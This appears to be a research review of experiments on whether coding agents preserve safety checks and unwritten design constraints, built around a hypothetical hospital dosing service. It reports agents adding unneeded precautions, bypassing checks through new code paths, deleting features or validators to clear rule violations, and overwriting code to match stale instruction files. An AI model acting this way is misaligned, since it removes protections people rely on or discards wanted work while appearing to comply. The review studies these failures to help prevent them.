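Nobody appears to have published an experiment that directly measures whether coding agents are more likely to remove a safety check when they aren't given the reason for it. Such an experiment would give agents the same code and request many times, include the reason in only half of the runs, and compare how often the agents kept the check. It would also need cases in which the reason shows that the check is obsolete, because otherwise an agent that never deletes anything would get a perfect score.

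The closest attempt is informal and concerns money, not safety. In a blog post, Pizzol describes 42 trials on four versions of a gift-card refund task, with varying comments in the code. The comments helped when they contained information that the code lacked and were near the lines that needed editing, but made almost no difference when the code already showed the rule. If this holds more widely, a comment about late acknowledgements beside the 240-second refusal should help, since the code shows the number but not the reason. But Pizzol ran only about ten trials per version, all on a single task.

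Researchers have run much larger experiments on related questions, such as whether models delete the same code a developer deleted and whether code stays secure after repeated edits. These experiments show when agents tend to keep too much and when they lose things they should keep, but none varies the reason for a safety check.

### Code that models fail to delete

When a change calls for deleting code, language models often leave some of it in place. Ebrahimi, Hasan and colleagues (2026), in *To Add Is Machine, To Delete Is Human*, call this deletion avoidance. They measured it on SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark of 500 tasks based on real problem reports. A model reads the report and edits the project, and its patch passes if the project's tests succeed. Each task comes with a human developer's patch, which they used as the reference.

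Their main measure is deletion recall, the share of the developer's deletions that the model also made:

```
                    deletions that developer and model both made
deletion recall  =  --------------------------------------------
                         all the developer's deletions
```

If the developer deleted ten lines and the model deleted eight of those plus five others, recall is 8/10, or 80%. The five extra deletions do not affect it. Deleting an identical line in a different place does not count as a match. The calculation excludes lines that the developer only moved within a function. Ebrahimi and colleagues computed recall for each task and then averaged over the tasks, so a task with one deleted line counts as much as a task with twenty.

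They compared patches from five models that had used the same agent software. On the 197 tasks that involved deletions and that all five models solved, average recall ranged from 65.2% for Kimi-K2 to 71.7% for Claude Opus 4.5. Trouble finding the right place explains only part of the gap. The models edited the right file for more than 92% of the deleted lines, and the right function, class or module for 68% to 74%, but they deleted the exact line in only 45% to 52% of cases. (These percentages count lines, so long deletions weigh more than they do in the recall figures.)

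Models often kept the old code and added a condition that steers around it, a pattern Ebrahimi and colleagues call Guard-and-Go. As an invented example, suppose a French customer reports that a shop's program leaves out tax. The cause is an outdated price calculation that the program uses for everyone. A developer would replace the calculation, but a model might write this:

```
if order.country == "FR":
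    total = price_with_tax(order)
else:
    total = old_price(order)
```

French customers now get the right price, but the outdated calculation still sets the price for everyone else. A language model sorted the patches and classified 29.0% of the 1,703 that passed as Guard-and-Go. In the most common form of Guard-and-Go, which this example shows, a new condition handles the reported case and the old code handles everything else.

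To see how much the original tests missed, Ebrahimi and colleagues added checks to 34 tasks. Each check fails if a particular piece of the code the developer deleted is still there. The researchers tested four newer models, including GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Opus 4.8. Of 136 attempts, 63.2% passed the original tests, but only 41.9% also passed the new checks. The checks look at the program's text, not its behavior, so they would also reject a patch that kept the old line and worked correctly. The drop shows that the original tests rarely require the deletion, but it is weaker evidence of how many patches were faulty.

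Bug fixes mix deletion with other work, so the team also built a benchmark of 200 tasks that involve only deletion. They chose hard tasks from real commits in popular repositories, each with at least three separate places to cut. The model received the complete file and a short request describing what to remove. Claude Opus 4.8 did best, with 79.0% of tasks correct, and the weakest of the twelve models got 18.0% correct. In about 70% of all failures, the model left in some of the code it was supposed to delete.

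Explicitly telling the models to delete the code instead of working around it changed success rates by at most 2.5 percentage points in either direction. Giving them the exact lines to delete helped much more, raising Claude Opus 4.8's success rate to 97.7%. But GPT-5.6 Sol improved only from 74.0% to 80.5%. It removed the required lines almost every time, but in 16.5% of tasks it also deleted other code or made some other invalid change.

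This second kind of error matters more for safety checks, and reducing the first kind may make it more common. Between GPT-4.1 and GPT-5.6 Sol, the number of tasks that failed because the model left code it should have removed fell from 114 to 20, but the number in which it removed everything required and made an invalid edit rose from 14 to 32. Ebrahimi and colleagues also trained a small model with extra examples of deletion. Incomplete deletions fell from 80.4% to 66.5% of tasks, while deletions that went too far rose from 10.6% to 16.8%. That was a single pilot, but a company that trains its models to delete more readily should test whether they also start deleting safety checks next to obsolete code.

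A model that avoids deleting code can still write a patch that bypasses a safety check while leaving every line of the check in place. If someone asks the model to add urgent doses, a Guard-and-Go patch would keep the 240-second refusal for routine doses but let urgent ones skip it.

### Precautions that nobody needed

Agents also add protection that a task doesn't call for. *ParanoiaEval* (Luo, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) uses 200 pairs of programming tasks built from 50 repositories. The tasks in each pair differ only in one fact, which determines whether a precaution is necessary. For example, the repository in one task might show that calls to a function always happen one at a time, so a lock against simultaneous calls would be useless. In the other task, that fact is missing or reversed. The fact always describes the situation and is never an instruction such as "do not add checks",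 so the agent has to work out whether the precaution is needed.

Eight models attempted each version three times, which makes 9,600 runs. Even with the fact in front of them, they took unnecessary precautions in between 11.2% of runs (Claude Sonnet 4.6) and 58.7% (Claude Opus 5). Averaged over the models, the effect of the fact depended heavily on what kind of fact it was:

| What the fact established | Runs with the precaution, fact absent | Runs with the precaution, fact present |
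|---|---|---|
| The risk cannot occur | 39.2% | 30.2% |
| Someone or something else deals with the risk | 21.8% | 20.9% |
| How much precaution is enough | 78.5% | 26.4% |
| The user has accepted the risk | 54.0% | 19.3% |

The first row is the closest to a safety rationale, because it concerns whether a danger exists, and the effect there was small. This may be because the fact was mostly in the repository in the first two rows, but in the user's instruction in the last two. The experiment can't separate the effect of a fact's location from the effect of its kind. If location explains the difference, a reason in a comment or decision record will influence agents less than the same reason in the user's request.

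But these facts gave the agents a reason to relax, whereas the dosing service's design note gives a reason to be careful. A generally cautious model might well disregard the facts but act on the note. To test this, Luo and colleagues would have needed tasks in which the agent could remove a precaution already in the code.

Unnecessary precautions usually do no visible damage, and 92.7% of the runs that contained one still completed the task. But developers disliked them. In a blind comparison of successful runs, twenty experienced developers would have accepted unchanged 38% of those with unnecessary precautions and 78% of the rest. AI companies therefore have a commercial reason to make their models add fewer precautions. That would improve most software, but a model that has learned to treat guards with no obvious purpose as clutter could be worse at maintaining the dosing service.

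In a second paper, *Over-Defense in Coding Agents Begins at Silent Forks* (Luo, Liu and colleagues, 2026), several of the same researchers looked for the cause. Companies commonly train coding models by rewarding them when the finished code passes its tests. The paper argues that such rewards cannot discourage excess caution at "silent forks", points where the agent's possible next actions differ in how much checking they do but all lead to the same outcome. For instance, once the requested test has passed, the agent can submit its work or run the whole test suite again. It succeeds either way, so both choices earn the same reward.

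The experiments used 48 test tasks and four recent models, including GPT-6.1-sol and Claude Opus 5.5. When the instruction specified how much checking to do, the models exceeded it in 2.6% to 21.4% of runs. When it didn't, they did more than the task required in 64.0% to 97.9% of runs. Nearly all of this excess was repeated or additional test runs, which wasted time but left the repository unchanged, so they added no needless guards to the code. They also provide little evidence about whether agents preserve existing guards.

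The argument about rewards also applies to safety checks. The dosing service passes its tests with or without the 240-second refusal, so a reward for passing tests would not teach a model to keep it. The silent-forks paper proposes training on pairs of actions taken from the same point, one proportionate and one excessive, along with pairs that penalise skipping a required check. In a small model this reduced excessive checking from 70.3% to 58.9% of runs. The method depends on a program that encodes which checks each task requires, and for the dosing service that information is in the missing design note.

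### Repeated requests to refactor

Refactoring means improving the structure of code without changing what it does. An agent can easily lose a check while refactoring, because the request lets it change anything and usually doesn't say when to stop. Jiang, Sabouri and colleagues (2026), in *Your Wish Is My Commit*, tested how agents respond when little is left to improve. They used 60 codebases: 50 small, clean solutions to textbook problems and 10 highly graded student programs in Java. A simulated user asked each of five models to refactor the code ten times in a row, without saying what to change or why.

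Only 454 of the 3,000 requests ended without an edit. Most of the measurable improvement in quality came from the first round, but the models kept editing. On the textbook problems, they rewrote 8 to 31 times the amount of original code before they first declined to change anything. Claude Opus 4.8 was the quickest to stop on those problems, but it often started again when the user repeated the request. On the student programs, it edited the code in 71.7% of the turns in which it also said no further change was needed.

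The models mostly added code. On the textbook problems, Claude Opus 4.8 created an average of 42.1 new code elements per codebase and deleted 6.6, and GPT-5.4 created 47.9 and deleted 16.4. These counts cover only classes, methods and similar named units, so they don't establish that the models also avoided deleting smaller pieces of code. If an agent removed a two-line check from a method but kept the method, the count would show an edited method and no deletion. Jiang and colleagues therefore show that refactoring makes code grow, but small pieces of the code could still be lost in the process.

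The simulated user was deliberately unreasonable, and few people would ask for the same vague improvement ten times. But the team found the same tendency in several large open-source projects, where a single request could change thousands of lines. With more edits, a check has more chances to be deleted, and a reviewer has to read more code to notice that it is gone.

### Security lost over several rounds of repair

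Other studies follow security protections through a series of edits, where losses are easier to see. In *Does Fixing Break Security?*, Agyekum and Santos (2026) examined infrastructure as code, the files that describe the servers, storage and permissions a company rents from a cloud provider. A language model wrote the files, a scanner checked their security settings, and the model received the findings and tried again, up to five times. The study used versions of Gemini 2.0 Flash and Mistral Large available in December 2024, so its results are now mainly of historical interest.

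The study covers 5,968 timelines, each following one task through one set-up. Agyekum and Santos counted a regression whenever a security test passed before a repair and failed after it. This happened in 13.8% of timelines by their loose measure and 3.3% by their strict one.

The two measures differ when a test applies to several resources. Suppose a file describes two encrypted storage areas, and a repair leaves one of them unencrypted. The loose measure counts this as a regression because the encryption test now fails for one area, while the strict measure doesn't because the test still passes for the other. Agyekum and Santos prefer the strict figure because most of the cases counted by the loose measure involve a test that passed for one resource and failed for another in the same file. But the strict measure misses losses of protection like the one in this example, so the true rate is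 probably somewhere between the two.

Outright removal of a security setting seems to have been rare, accounting for 3.6% of the repairs with a regression under the loose measure and 8.2% under the strict one. The usual cause, in 79.0% and 68.4% of cases, was restructuring, in which the model reorganised the file and left out a setting that the old version had. The removal figures are minimums, because a repair counted as removal only if no restructuring was found. A repair that reorganised the file and also deleted an encryption setting counted as restructuring.

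Either way, these losses resemble those in instruction files, where Chakrabarti found that maintainers rarely deleted individual lines but discarded many in rewrites. Repairs that caused a regression changed 140 lines on average, compared with 54 for other repairs. More than a third of the loose regressions were later corrected, partly because a scanner kept reporting the failed test, but nothing in the dosing service would report a missing delay.

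No one seems to have repeated the study exactly with current models. The nearest study of newer models, *SCAFFOLD-CEGIS* (Chen, Bian and colleagues, 2026), tested GPT-5-nano, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and DeepSeek-V3 on 24 small, ordinary Python and Java programs. Each program began with working defences, such as checks on user input, and then went through ten rounds of requests for new features, better speed, stronger security or vague improvements. At the end, a scanner found more serious vulnerabilities than at the start in 10.5% of the ten-round series for GPT-5-nano, 6.2% for Claude Sonnet 4.5 and 4.2% for DeepSeek-V3.

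A scanner looks for known patterns of dangerous code, so it can miss the removal of a defence. In one case, when asked to "simplify the code", the model deleted a function called `validate_user_input`. The scanner did not flag the deletion because the remaining code still queried the database in an approved way. In another case, when asked for an administrator shortcut, the model wrote a route that skipped the permission checks, much like the urgent-dose button.

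To catch such losses, Chen and colleagues had another model, Claude Opus 4.5, look for missing defences before and after each series. They compared several safeguards on GPT-5-nano:

| Safeguard | Series that got worse according to the scanner | Series that lost defences according to the reviewing model |
|---|---|---|
| None | 11.5% | 12.5% |
| Security advice in the prompt | 9.4% | 10.4% |
| Reject edits that fail the tests | 10.4% | 22.9% |
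| Reject edits that add scanner warnings | 0.0% | 20.8% |
| Both kinds of rejection | 0.0% | 12.5% |
| Full system that also protects identified defences | 0.0% | 2.1% |

Rejecting edits that failed tests or were flagged by a scanner did not reduce the loss of defences, and either check alone may have increased it. Chen and colleagues suggest that a model treats a clean scan as proof of safety and then attempts bolder changes. This explanation is speculative, and the increase may be due to chance. If each safeguard ran on 96 series, as in the main experiment, the difference between 12.5% and 20.8% is eight series. The counts also depend on one model's judgement of what is missing. It is safer to conclude that passing tests and a clean scan are poor evidence that old defences are still there.

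This study is closer to the missing experiment than the other larger studies, because the programs contained real protective code and some requests encouraged the model to remove it. But Chen and colleagues did not vary whether the code included an explanation of its defences, so the study cannot show whether an explanation would have kept the model from removing them.

### How the task shifts the error

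Together, the experiments suggest that the request strongly influences which mistake an agent makes. An agent can usually resolve a bug report by adding a condition. A request to simplify encourages it to remove code, and a protective function is easy to remove when it has no visible effect on the tests.

Written instructions can also lead an agent to remove code. *Stale Instruction Files Override the Code in Coding Agents* (2026) gave agents an AGENTS.md file that conflicted with the project's working code. In 20 of 80 runs, OpenAI's Codex CLI rewrote existing code to match the file, removing a median of 198 lines. The project's original tests failed in 17 of those 20 runs. Claude Code never rewrote the existing code, and one added sentence stopped Codex CLI from doing so. A complaint about a change can also lead to deletion. *Fixed or Deleted?* (2026) found agents deleting a new feature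 to clear a rule violation.

Moving a program to a new system may be riskier still, because anything the agent fails to carry over disappears without a deletion. *Legacy System Modernization with Coding Agents* (2026) describes a project in which the agent transferred rules written as explicit validations in the old code but missed rules that depended on optional parameters or on settings loaded at startup. One of the missed rules had prevented users from deleting certain codes that the system relied on. The 240-second refusal is explicit, so an agent would have a fair chance of carrying it over. The chance would be lower if the hospital had kept the number in a configuration database.

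Programmers who work with agents also complain about the opposite habit of keeping too much code. In *Chesterton's Thicket, an LLM code anti pattern*, the blogger subjunct argues that agents assume all existing code is there for a reason, but rarely know the reason because they remember nothing from earlier sessions. They therefore preserve every constraint, including ones that somebody added the day before and now wants to replace. The post has no data, though its argument fits the results on bug fixes. Ebrahimi and colleagues suggest instead that models have had too little training in deletion. Their small training pilot succeeded, which gives that explanation some support. The explanation matters in practice because an agent that keeps a check out of habit may drop it as soon as a request favors removing it.

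### Why these results do not transfer neatly to safety checks

In the deletion benchmarks, a developer had already decided that the code should go, so the right answer was to delete it, and the request or bug report contained at least some of the evidence. Agents should usually keep a safety check whose reason is missing, and the evidence for keeping it is somewhere else. A recall of 70% therefore doesn't mean that agents would wrongly keep 30% of obsolete safety checks, and certainly not that they would wrongly delete 70% of necessary ones.

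The experiments on unnecessary precautions concern protection that an agent adds during its own task. These precautions tend to come from general knowledge, such as the fact that files can become corrupted or that two processes can interfere with each other. The dosing service's delay is there because of how one model of pump behaves on a busy ward, which an agent's general knowledge wouldn't cover. An agent could therefore add a needless backup and delete the delay in the same session.

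Security code falls somewhere in between. An agent can roughly infer what a function protects against from a name such as `validate_user_input`, and training data contain many explanations of why programs validate input. GPT-5-nano deleted that function anyway, so checks with less informative names may be at even greater risk. But GPT-5-nano is a small model from 2025, and a stronger one might have kept the function while still misjudging an unexplained comparison with the number 240.

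Tools built to remove clutter show how similar the two kinds of code can look. *The Order Is the Guarantee* (2026) presents a method that proposes single statements for deletion from AI-written programs, including guards that other code has made redundant and fallback logic that protected an environment that no longer exists. The paper describes these as statements whose removal "preserves all tested behavior", a description that also fits the 240-second refusal.

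## Controlled tests with rules that the code does not reveal

An agent can at least see the 240-second refusal in the code. Many projects also have rules that don't appear in the code, such as which part of a program may use the database or which errors a function must let through. These are design constraints, project-specific rules that limit how anyone may change the code, and tests often don't cover them.

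An agent can go wrong with such a rule in three ways. Suppose the hospital requires every pump command to go through the dosing module because that module enforces the delay. An agent that doesn't know the rule may send urgent doses straight to the pump. An agent that has read the rule may do the same because it doesn't notice that the rule applies to the new button. Or an agent may follow only the letter of the rule by adding a function to the dosing module that forwards urgent commands without the delay.

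Writing the rule down helps an agent that didn't know it. If the agent has read the rule but fails to apply it, a check has to catch the violation. A check that tests only the rule's wording will miss an agent that follows the wording but defeats the purpose.

### Constraints from review discussions

*Does Pass Rate Tell the Whole Story?* (Yu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) introduces SWE-Shield, a benchmark of constraints that developers had stated only in code reviews. A language model read the review threads six comments at a time and extracted each suggestion with its reason. Software then compared the first and last versions of the code to see whether developers had adopted each suggestion, and merged suggestions about the same problem into a single constraint. This produced 10,885 constraints. The team linked 2,458 of them to bug reports, and after people reviewed every link, 1,787 remained,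 covering 495 bug reports in six projects.

One issue concerned duplicate results from database queries in Django, a framework for building websites. A developer had tried to fix it by adding a call to `distinct()`, which tells the database to drop duplicates. The fix passed the tests and the project accepted it, but developers later reverted it because it didn't handle duplicates correctly on PostgreSQL, one of the databases Django supports. The issue stayed open for nearly ten years, until reviewers compared three solutions and chose a different one. When Yu and colleagues gave the issue to an agent running Gemini 3 Pro, it added `distinct()` and passed every test. The code probably contained no warning against this, since a revert normally leaves no trace of the rejected idea in the code.

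On the issues from Django and SymPy, a mathematics library, three agents passed the tests 70% to 76% of the time, but only 33% to 43% of their patches satisfied the design constraints. That range somewhat exaggerates the problem, because no constraint applied to 21% to 24% of patches, and these were not counted as satisfying the constraints. Among the remaining patches, 43% to 54% met every constraint that applied, so about half broke at least one.

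Passing the tests was almost unrelated to satisfying the constraints. Yu and colleagues measured the association with Cramér's V, which runs from 0 for no association to 1 for a perfect one, and the highest value for any agent was 0.12. The association was weak partly because, when choosing the constraints, they left out descriptions of purely functional bugs, which tests are good at catching. Still, a team can't use a passing test suite as evidence that an agent has respected the team's unwritten rules.

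The results also depend on how well language models judge patches. Three models voted on whether each patch satisfied each constraint. Two experienced developers checked a sample of 318 patches, and their judgements matched the models' 80.8% of the time. If the models' errors are random, they would make the association look weaker than it is and some good patches look like violations.

Some constraints also came from the review of the same pull request that fixed the issue. Reviewers often comment because something in the first draft is wrong, so the human author may have broken the same constraint before the review. Yu and colleagues did not score developers' first drafts, and they found that even some accepted fixes broke relevant constraints. Their study shows that agents often miss what reviewers care about, but it does not show that agents miss more than people do.

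### Rules the agent does not know

In *Fixed or Deleted?*, Laura Wynter compared violations of hidden rules with problems an agent can see in the code. Wynter prepared 30 pull requests for ten open-source projects, planted violations in 25 and left 5 correct. Three Claude models reviewed each pull request five times, with instructions to fix any problems the pull request introduced. Some violations were visible in the code, such as a renamed function that other code still called by its old name. Others were of a project convention, such as a ban on printing to the console from certain code, or an architecture rule, such as a ban on the data layer importing from the web layer.

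This table shows how many runs ended in a repair when the agents worked alone. It leaves out the pull requests with several kinds of violation.

| Model | Visible in the code | Project convention | Architecture rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| Haiku 4.5 (small) | 15 of 15 | 11 of 40 | 5 of 45 |
| Sonnet 5.5 (medium) | 15 of 15 | 20 of 40 | 19 of 45 |
| Fable 5.1 (large) | 14 of 15 | 21 of 40 | 13 of 45 |

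The first column covers only three pull requests, but the difference is very large. The agents also had some information about the rules, because four of the ten projects had instruction files that described some of them.

However, ignorance explains only part of the low scores for architecture rules. In 24 of its 45 runs, Fable removed the violation by deleting the new feature, which Wynter did not count as a repair. Including those runs, the violation was gone in 37 of the 45. Haiku, which deleted features much less often, probably failed to recognise most of the violations.

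An agent that doesn't know a rule may also not know that there is a rule to look for. Jiang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) studied this in *PRAXIS*, using programming tasks from specialised projects. An agent running DeepSeek-V3.2 solved 19.1% of them. Giving it the source code of everything the solution depended on raised this only to about 23%, and adding the agent's own summaries of that code helped very little.

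In one task, the agent had to set up a system that finds passages relevant to a user's question by comparing numerical representations of the question and the passages. The project put every question into a fixed template before converting it to numbers, so the passages had to go into the same template, but nothing in the code stated this. The agent converted the passages without the template. It also failed to register its language model in a shared list, so other parts of the program would have silently used a default model. The code ran without errors but failed every test. The agent had never looked for either rule, and its written reasoning gave no sign that it suspected anything was missing.

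Jiang, Zhang and colleagues propose PRAXIS, a method that has an agent practise on the project first. It removes the body of an existing function, has the agent rewrite it, and runs both versions on the same inputs. When the results differ, the agent writes a note about what it got wrong and attaches it to that part of the code. Later agents see the note automatically when they open or edit the code. PRAXIS raised DeepSeek-V3.2's success rate from 19.1% to 32.1%. The rate was 28.2% when the notes came from a text search instead of appearing automatically. The benefit varied between models, from under 2 percentage points for Qwen3.6-Plus to almost 27 for GPT-5.5.

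The method used by Jiang, Zhang and colleagues recovers some of this knowledge from the existing code's behaviour, so their claim that it exists only in developers' minds can't be quite right. In the dosing service, an agent that practised on the command function could discover that the original refuses a second command within 240 seconds, if one of the practice inputs tested this. A note recording this might well stop a later agent from deleting the check, but it could not include the reason for the 240-second delay.

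Even an agent that knows where the rules are may not read them. In *Correct Code, Broken Contributions?*, Dang, Goh and colleagues (2026) gave agents the web address of a project's rules for contributors and told them to look there before starting. The agents tried to open the rules in only 28.9% of runs, with rates ranging from 2.8% to 75.6% depending on the model and the software running it. They retrieved any of the text in only 12.6% of runs. Some of the failures were technical, such as a limit on how much text a tool could return.

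### Rules the agent has read but does not apply

Dang and colleagues also put the rules in a local file and told the agents to read it. The agents opened the file in 91.6% of runs and received nearly all of its contents. Their compliance with the rules that applied rose by 8.75 percentage points, from about 57% to about 66%, so they still broke about a third of them. Even with the file, they followed only 27% to 31% of the rules about AI-assisted contributions, such as a requirement to disclose the use of AI. Programs checked compliance, which avoids relying on a model as judge, but human reviewers rejected about one in eight of the programs they sampled. Most of the rules concerned documentation, style and tests, and an agent might take a rule about patient safety more seriously.

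Supplying the constraints had a similarly modest effect in SWE-Shield. Yu and colleagues gave agents the constraints for each issue and asked them to revise their patches. Claude Sonnet 4.5 improved the most, with its share of patches that violated a constraint falling 6.35 percentage points, from 37.15% to 30.80%. The share stayed above 30% for every model tested. All but one of the models also passed fewer tests after revising.

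Some of the remaining violations may be mistakes by the judges. The agents were also revising patches they had already written, and their tendency to avoid deleting code may have made them less likely to start again. In one case, the constraint required the agent to reuse the project's existing minimum and maximum functions. The revised patch used them in some circumstances and kept its own version for others.

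*SWE-Gate* (He, Wang and colleagues, 2026) took constraints from real code reviews and used an AI agent to build 303 repair tasks around them, each with one test for the bug and another for the constraint. The agents under test received the constraint in writing. Of their 644 repairs that fixed the bug, 221 (34%) broke the constraint. Ignorance of the constraint can't explain these failures, and neither can a model misjudging the repairs, because a program checked them. The tasks were designed so that a natural fix could break the constraint, so the rate may well be lower in everyday work.

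A case from Tiktoken, a library that splits text into units for language models, is particularly similar to the dosing service. Tiktoken's encoder fails on certain malformed characters. The existing code catches this failure, repairs the text and tries again, and a comment explains why. *Acquiring and Verifying Repository Norms for Coding Agents* (He, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes an experiment in which an agent running DeepSeek V4 Flash had to add a way of encoding long text in overlapping pieces. The request required it to preserve the recovery step for ordinary encoding, and it did. But its new code called the encoder without the recovery step, and still passed all 18 functional checks.

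The recovery step had become a bypassed check, like the 240-second refusal in the urgent-dose example. The agent had probably read the comment, since it kept the code the comment explained, but it apparently missed that the same reason applied to the new route. This is one run of one model, but it suggests that a comment can protect the lines beside it without protecting the constraint elsewhere. It might have worked better to write in the comment that any code calling this encoder needs the recovery step.

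### Several requirements at once

A safety constraint is usually only one of many things an agent has to get right. In *Constraint Decay*, Dente, Satriani and Papotti (2026) tested what happens as requirements accumulate. Agents had to build the server for a blogging site from a fixed specification. The simplest version specified only the web framework. Harder versions added one to three structural requirements: a layered architecture, a particular database and a particular library for using it. The same 291 checks measured how well each server worked.

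The more capable combinations of model and agent software lost 30 percentage points on average between the simplest and hardest versions. Qwen3-Coder-Next fell from 73.0% of checks passed to 27.6% with one agent program, while MiniMax-M2.5 fell only from 95.6% to 78.6%.

The agents mostly obeyed their instructions, although the name "constraint decay" might suggest that they gradually forgot them. Dente and colleagues gave a score of zero to any server that broke a structural requirement, but the average loss was still 28 points without this penalty. The servers usually had the required structure but worked less well. The kind of requirement also mattered more than the number of requirements. Specifying the PostgreSQL database lowered the score by 19 points and specifying the layered architecture lowered it by 9, but specifying the database library lowered it by less than 2. This experiment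 is therefore weak evidence that agents drop safety constraints when they have too many, and better evidence that obeying one requirement can lead an agent to make mistakes elsewhere.

*Large Language Models Can Follow Instructions, But Not Many at Once* (2026) measures more directly how the number of instructions affects compliance, although it tests general instructions and not code maintenance. Each added instruction reduced compliance by about 2% of its current level for Claude 4.7 and 28% for a DeepSeek model. By the paper's fitted formula, Claude would keep 85% of its single-instruction performance with eight instructions, and the DeepSeek model would keep 10%. Many context files hold far more than eight instructions, so the choice of model could greatly affect whether an agent follows the instruction about the pump.

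Agents also have trouble following an order or priority among requirements. *ANCHOR* (2026), a benchmark of coding tasks, includes constraints linked in these ways. As the number of links rose from one to four, agents' compliance with them fell from 54.3% to 44.0% in one agent program and from 53.3% to 40.1% in another. When agents got a priority wrong, they tended to make the most direct functional fix and neglect the engineering requirement that should have come first. An agent asked to simplify the retry code could make the same mistake if it treats the simplification as its main job and the delay as a detail.

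### A checker that points to the violation

In another set of runs, Wynter gave the agents findings from CodeAssure, a commercial checker. Each finding showed where the code broke a rule and what a repair should achieve, but not the repair itself. The table shows the share of runs in which the agent repaired the violations, the final code compiled and the new feature was still present.

| Model | Working alone | With the checker |
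|---|---|---|
| Haiku 4.5 | 26% | 69% |
| Sonnet 5.5 | 46% | 90% |
| Fable 5.1 | 45% | 93% |

Wynter's company sells this checker and had configured it with each project's rules, including the kinds of rule that the planted violations broke. The same team also wrote the program that scored the repairs, though separately from the checker. Agents using the checker had different instructions than agents working alone, and they got a second attempt if problems remained. The results are best read as showing what an agent can do once somebody has identified the rules and encoded them correctly. Nine free code-analysis tools without the projects' rules found only 8 of the 31 planted violations.

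This is a much larger gain than agents got from lists of rules in the other experiments, though the comparison is rough because the studies used different models and tasks. A likely reason is that an agent given a list has to work out which rules apply and where, while the checker does that for it. An agent building the urgent-dose button would probably benefit more from a message that its new function bypasses the dosing module than from the same rule among dozens in a context file.

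The checker also stopped agents from changing code that was already correct. Working alone on the five clean pull requests, Haiku edited the code in 64% of runs and Sonnet in all of them. Fable edited it in 80% and removed the feature in the other 20%. When the checker reported no problems, none of the models changed anything in their 75 runs. Part of this difference may come from the instructions, since the agents working alone were told to look for problems and the others were told only to fix reported ones.

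But an agent can rely on a checker too much. One pull request contained four broken calls to a function, and the checker reported only one. Haiku fixed just that call in four of its five runs, and the checker then reported that nothing was left to fix. Without the checker, Haiku fixed the whole problem every time. If the hospital's checker covered the dosing module but not a maintenance tool that also controls the pump, a clean report could similarly discourage an agent from looking further.

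### Clearing a violation by deleting the feature

When working alone, Fable removed the new feature in 44 of its 125 runs on the faulty pull requests. Sonnet did so in 31 runs and Haiku in 13. Deleting a new file that contains a forbidden import removes the violation and literally satisfies an instruction to fix any problems that the pull request introduces, but it also discards the work that somebody wanted to add. A score based only on whether the violation was gone would have given Fable 80% when working alone, although it properly repaired the code in only 45% of runs.

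CodeAssure includes a deletion check, which reports when a file that the pull request added has disappeared. To measure the check's effect, Wynter repeated the runs with it switched off and the other findings still on. The numbers below are runs, out of 125, in which the agent removed the feature.

| Model | Working alone | Checker, deletion check off | Checker, deletion check on |
|---|---|---|---|
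| Haiku 4.5 | 13 | 19 | 7 |
| Sonnet 5.5 | 31 | 29 | 2 |
| Fable 5.1 | 44 | 17 | 0 |

When told exactly which rule they had broken, Sonnet made barely fewer deletions and Haiku made more. Both models mostly stopped deleting once the checker treated the deletion itself as a problem. Telling an agent a rule therefore doesn't ensure that it will preserve everything else that matters while complying.

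The deleted files were new additions rather than long-standing safety checks, and the instructions directed the agent to the new changes. An agent that undoes a recent proposal may be much more careful with established code, so the experiment does not show how often an agent would delete the 240-second refusal in order to clear a warning about it.

The deletion check missed a less obvious kind of deletion. In two Python pull requests, the file that defined a data format contained a validator, a function that rejects bad data. The validator used code from a part of the program that the file was not allowed to import from. In 21 runs across the different set-ups, the agent deleted the validator and kept the file, leaving nothing to reject the bad data. The check was on in eight of those runs, but it looked only for missing or emptied files. Moving the validator to another part of the program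 would have satisfied the rule and kept the protection.

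## Pull requests and incident reports from agents in use

Experimenters often choose tasks that agents are likely to fail, so failure rates in experiments are a poor guide to ordinary work. Public pull requests and bug trackers record ordinary work. They can show that an agent removed something, but they seldom show whether anyone had written down its purpose.

### Breaking changes in Python projects

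A breaking change is an edit that can stop other code from working with a program. Renaming a function, for example, breaks any program that still calls it by the old name. *Safer Builders, Risky Maintainers* (Ferdous, Chowdhury and colleagues, 2026) compares how often agents and people make such changes in Python projects from AIDev, a public collection of pull requests by agents that also includes some by people.

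The researchers kept only pull requests for five kinds of work, 4,798 from agents and 1,026 from people. For each edit, a program reconstructed the code before and after, parsed each version into a tree of classes, functions and parameters, and looked for 17 patterns that usually break other code, such as a missing public function. Two of the researchers checked 94 of the flagged changes, and one confirmed 90 while the other confirmed 88. This shows that false alarms were rare, but not how many breaking changes the program missed.

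The table shows the share of file patches with at least one breaking change. A file patch is the set of edits that one commit makes to one file.

| Kind of work | Agents | People |
|---|---|---|
| New features | 2.89% | 7.74% |
| Bug fixes | 2.69% | 5.32% |
| Performance | 4.12% | 0.90% |
| Refactoring | 6.72% | 4.36% |
| Chores (routine upkeep) | 9.35% | 4.95% |
| All five | 3.45% | 7.40% |

Ferdous and colleagues conclude that agents are safer than people at building and riskier at maintenance. The table doesn't quite support this, because agents did better than people at fixing bugs, which is also maintenance, and worse at performance work, which the paper counts as building. It may be more accurate to say that agents did worse at work that is mostly supposed to leave a program's behaviour unchanged.

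The human figures for that work rest on fairly little data. People's overall rate is so close to their rate for new features that new features must make up at least 86% of their file patches, which leaves about 5,200 for the other four kinds of work. Human pull requests averaged 36 file patches, compared with five for agents, so a few large refactorings could have moved the human rate considerably. Ferdous and colleagues did not test whether the differences could be due to chance. The agents they studied date from 2025 or earlier.

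A breaking change is also only loosely related to the loss of a safety constraint. An agent that deleted the 240-second refusal would not change the function's name or parameters, so the program would not detect a breaking change. If the hospital instead required every command to include a prescription number, so that the service could recognise a repeated dose, the new parameter would count as a breaking change even though it made patients safer.

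The agents' low rates for features and fixes may come partly from Guard-and-Go patches, which work around old code instead of replacing it. Existing callers can still use the old function, so nothing breaks, even if the new code bypasses a check.

### Security weaknesses that agents add

Sakib, Banik and Jadliwala (2026), in *Trust but Verify?*, used two language models to look for security smells, patterns that suggest a weakness, in 4,022 agent pull requests from AIDev. They examined only files where mistakes are especially risky, such as build settings, cloud configuration and shell scripts. They found at least one smell in 38.9% of the pull requests. Of all the smells, 82.3% concerned the software supply chain, mostly instructions to install whatever version of a component is current instead of a fixed one. When the team compared the models' results with human labels for 376 file changes,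 about 91% of the smells the models flagged were correct, and the models found about 78% of the smells people had found.

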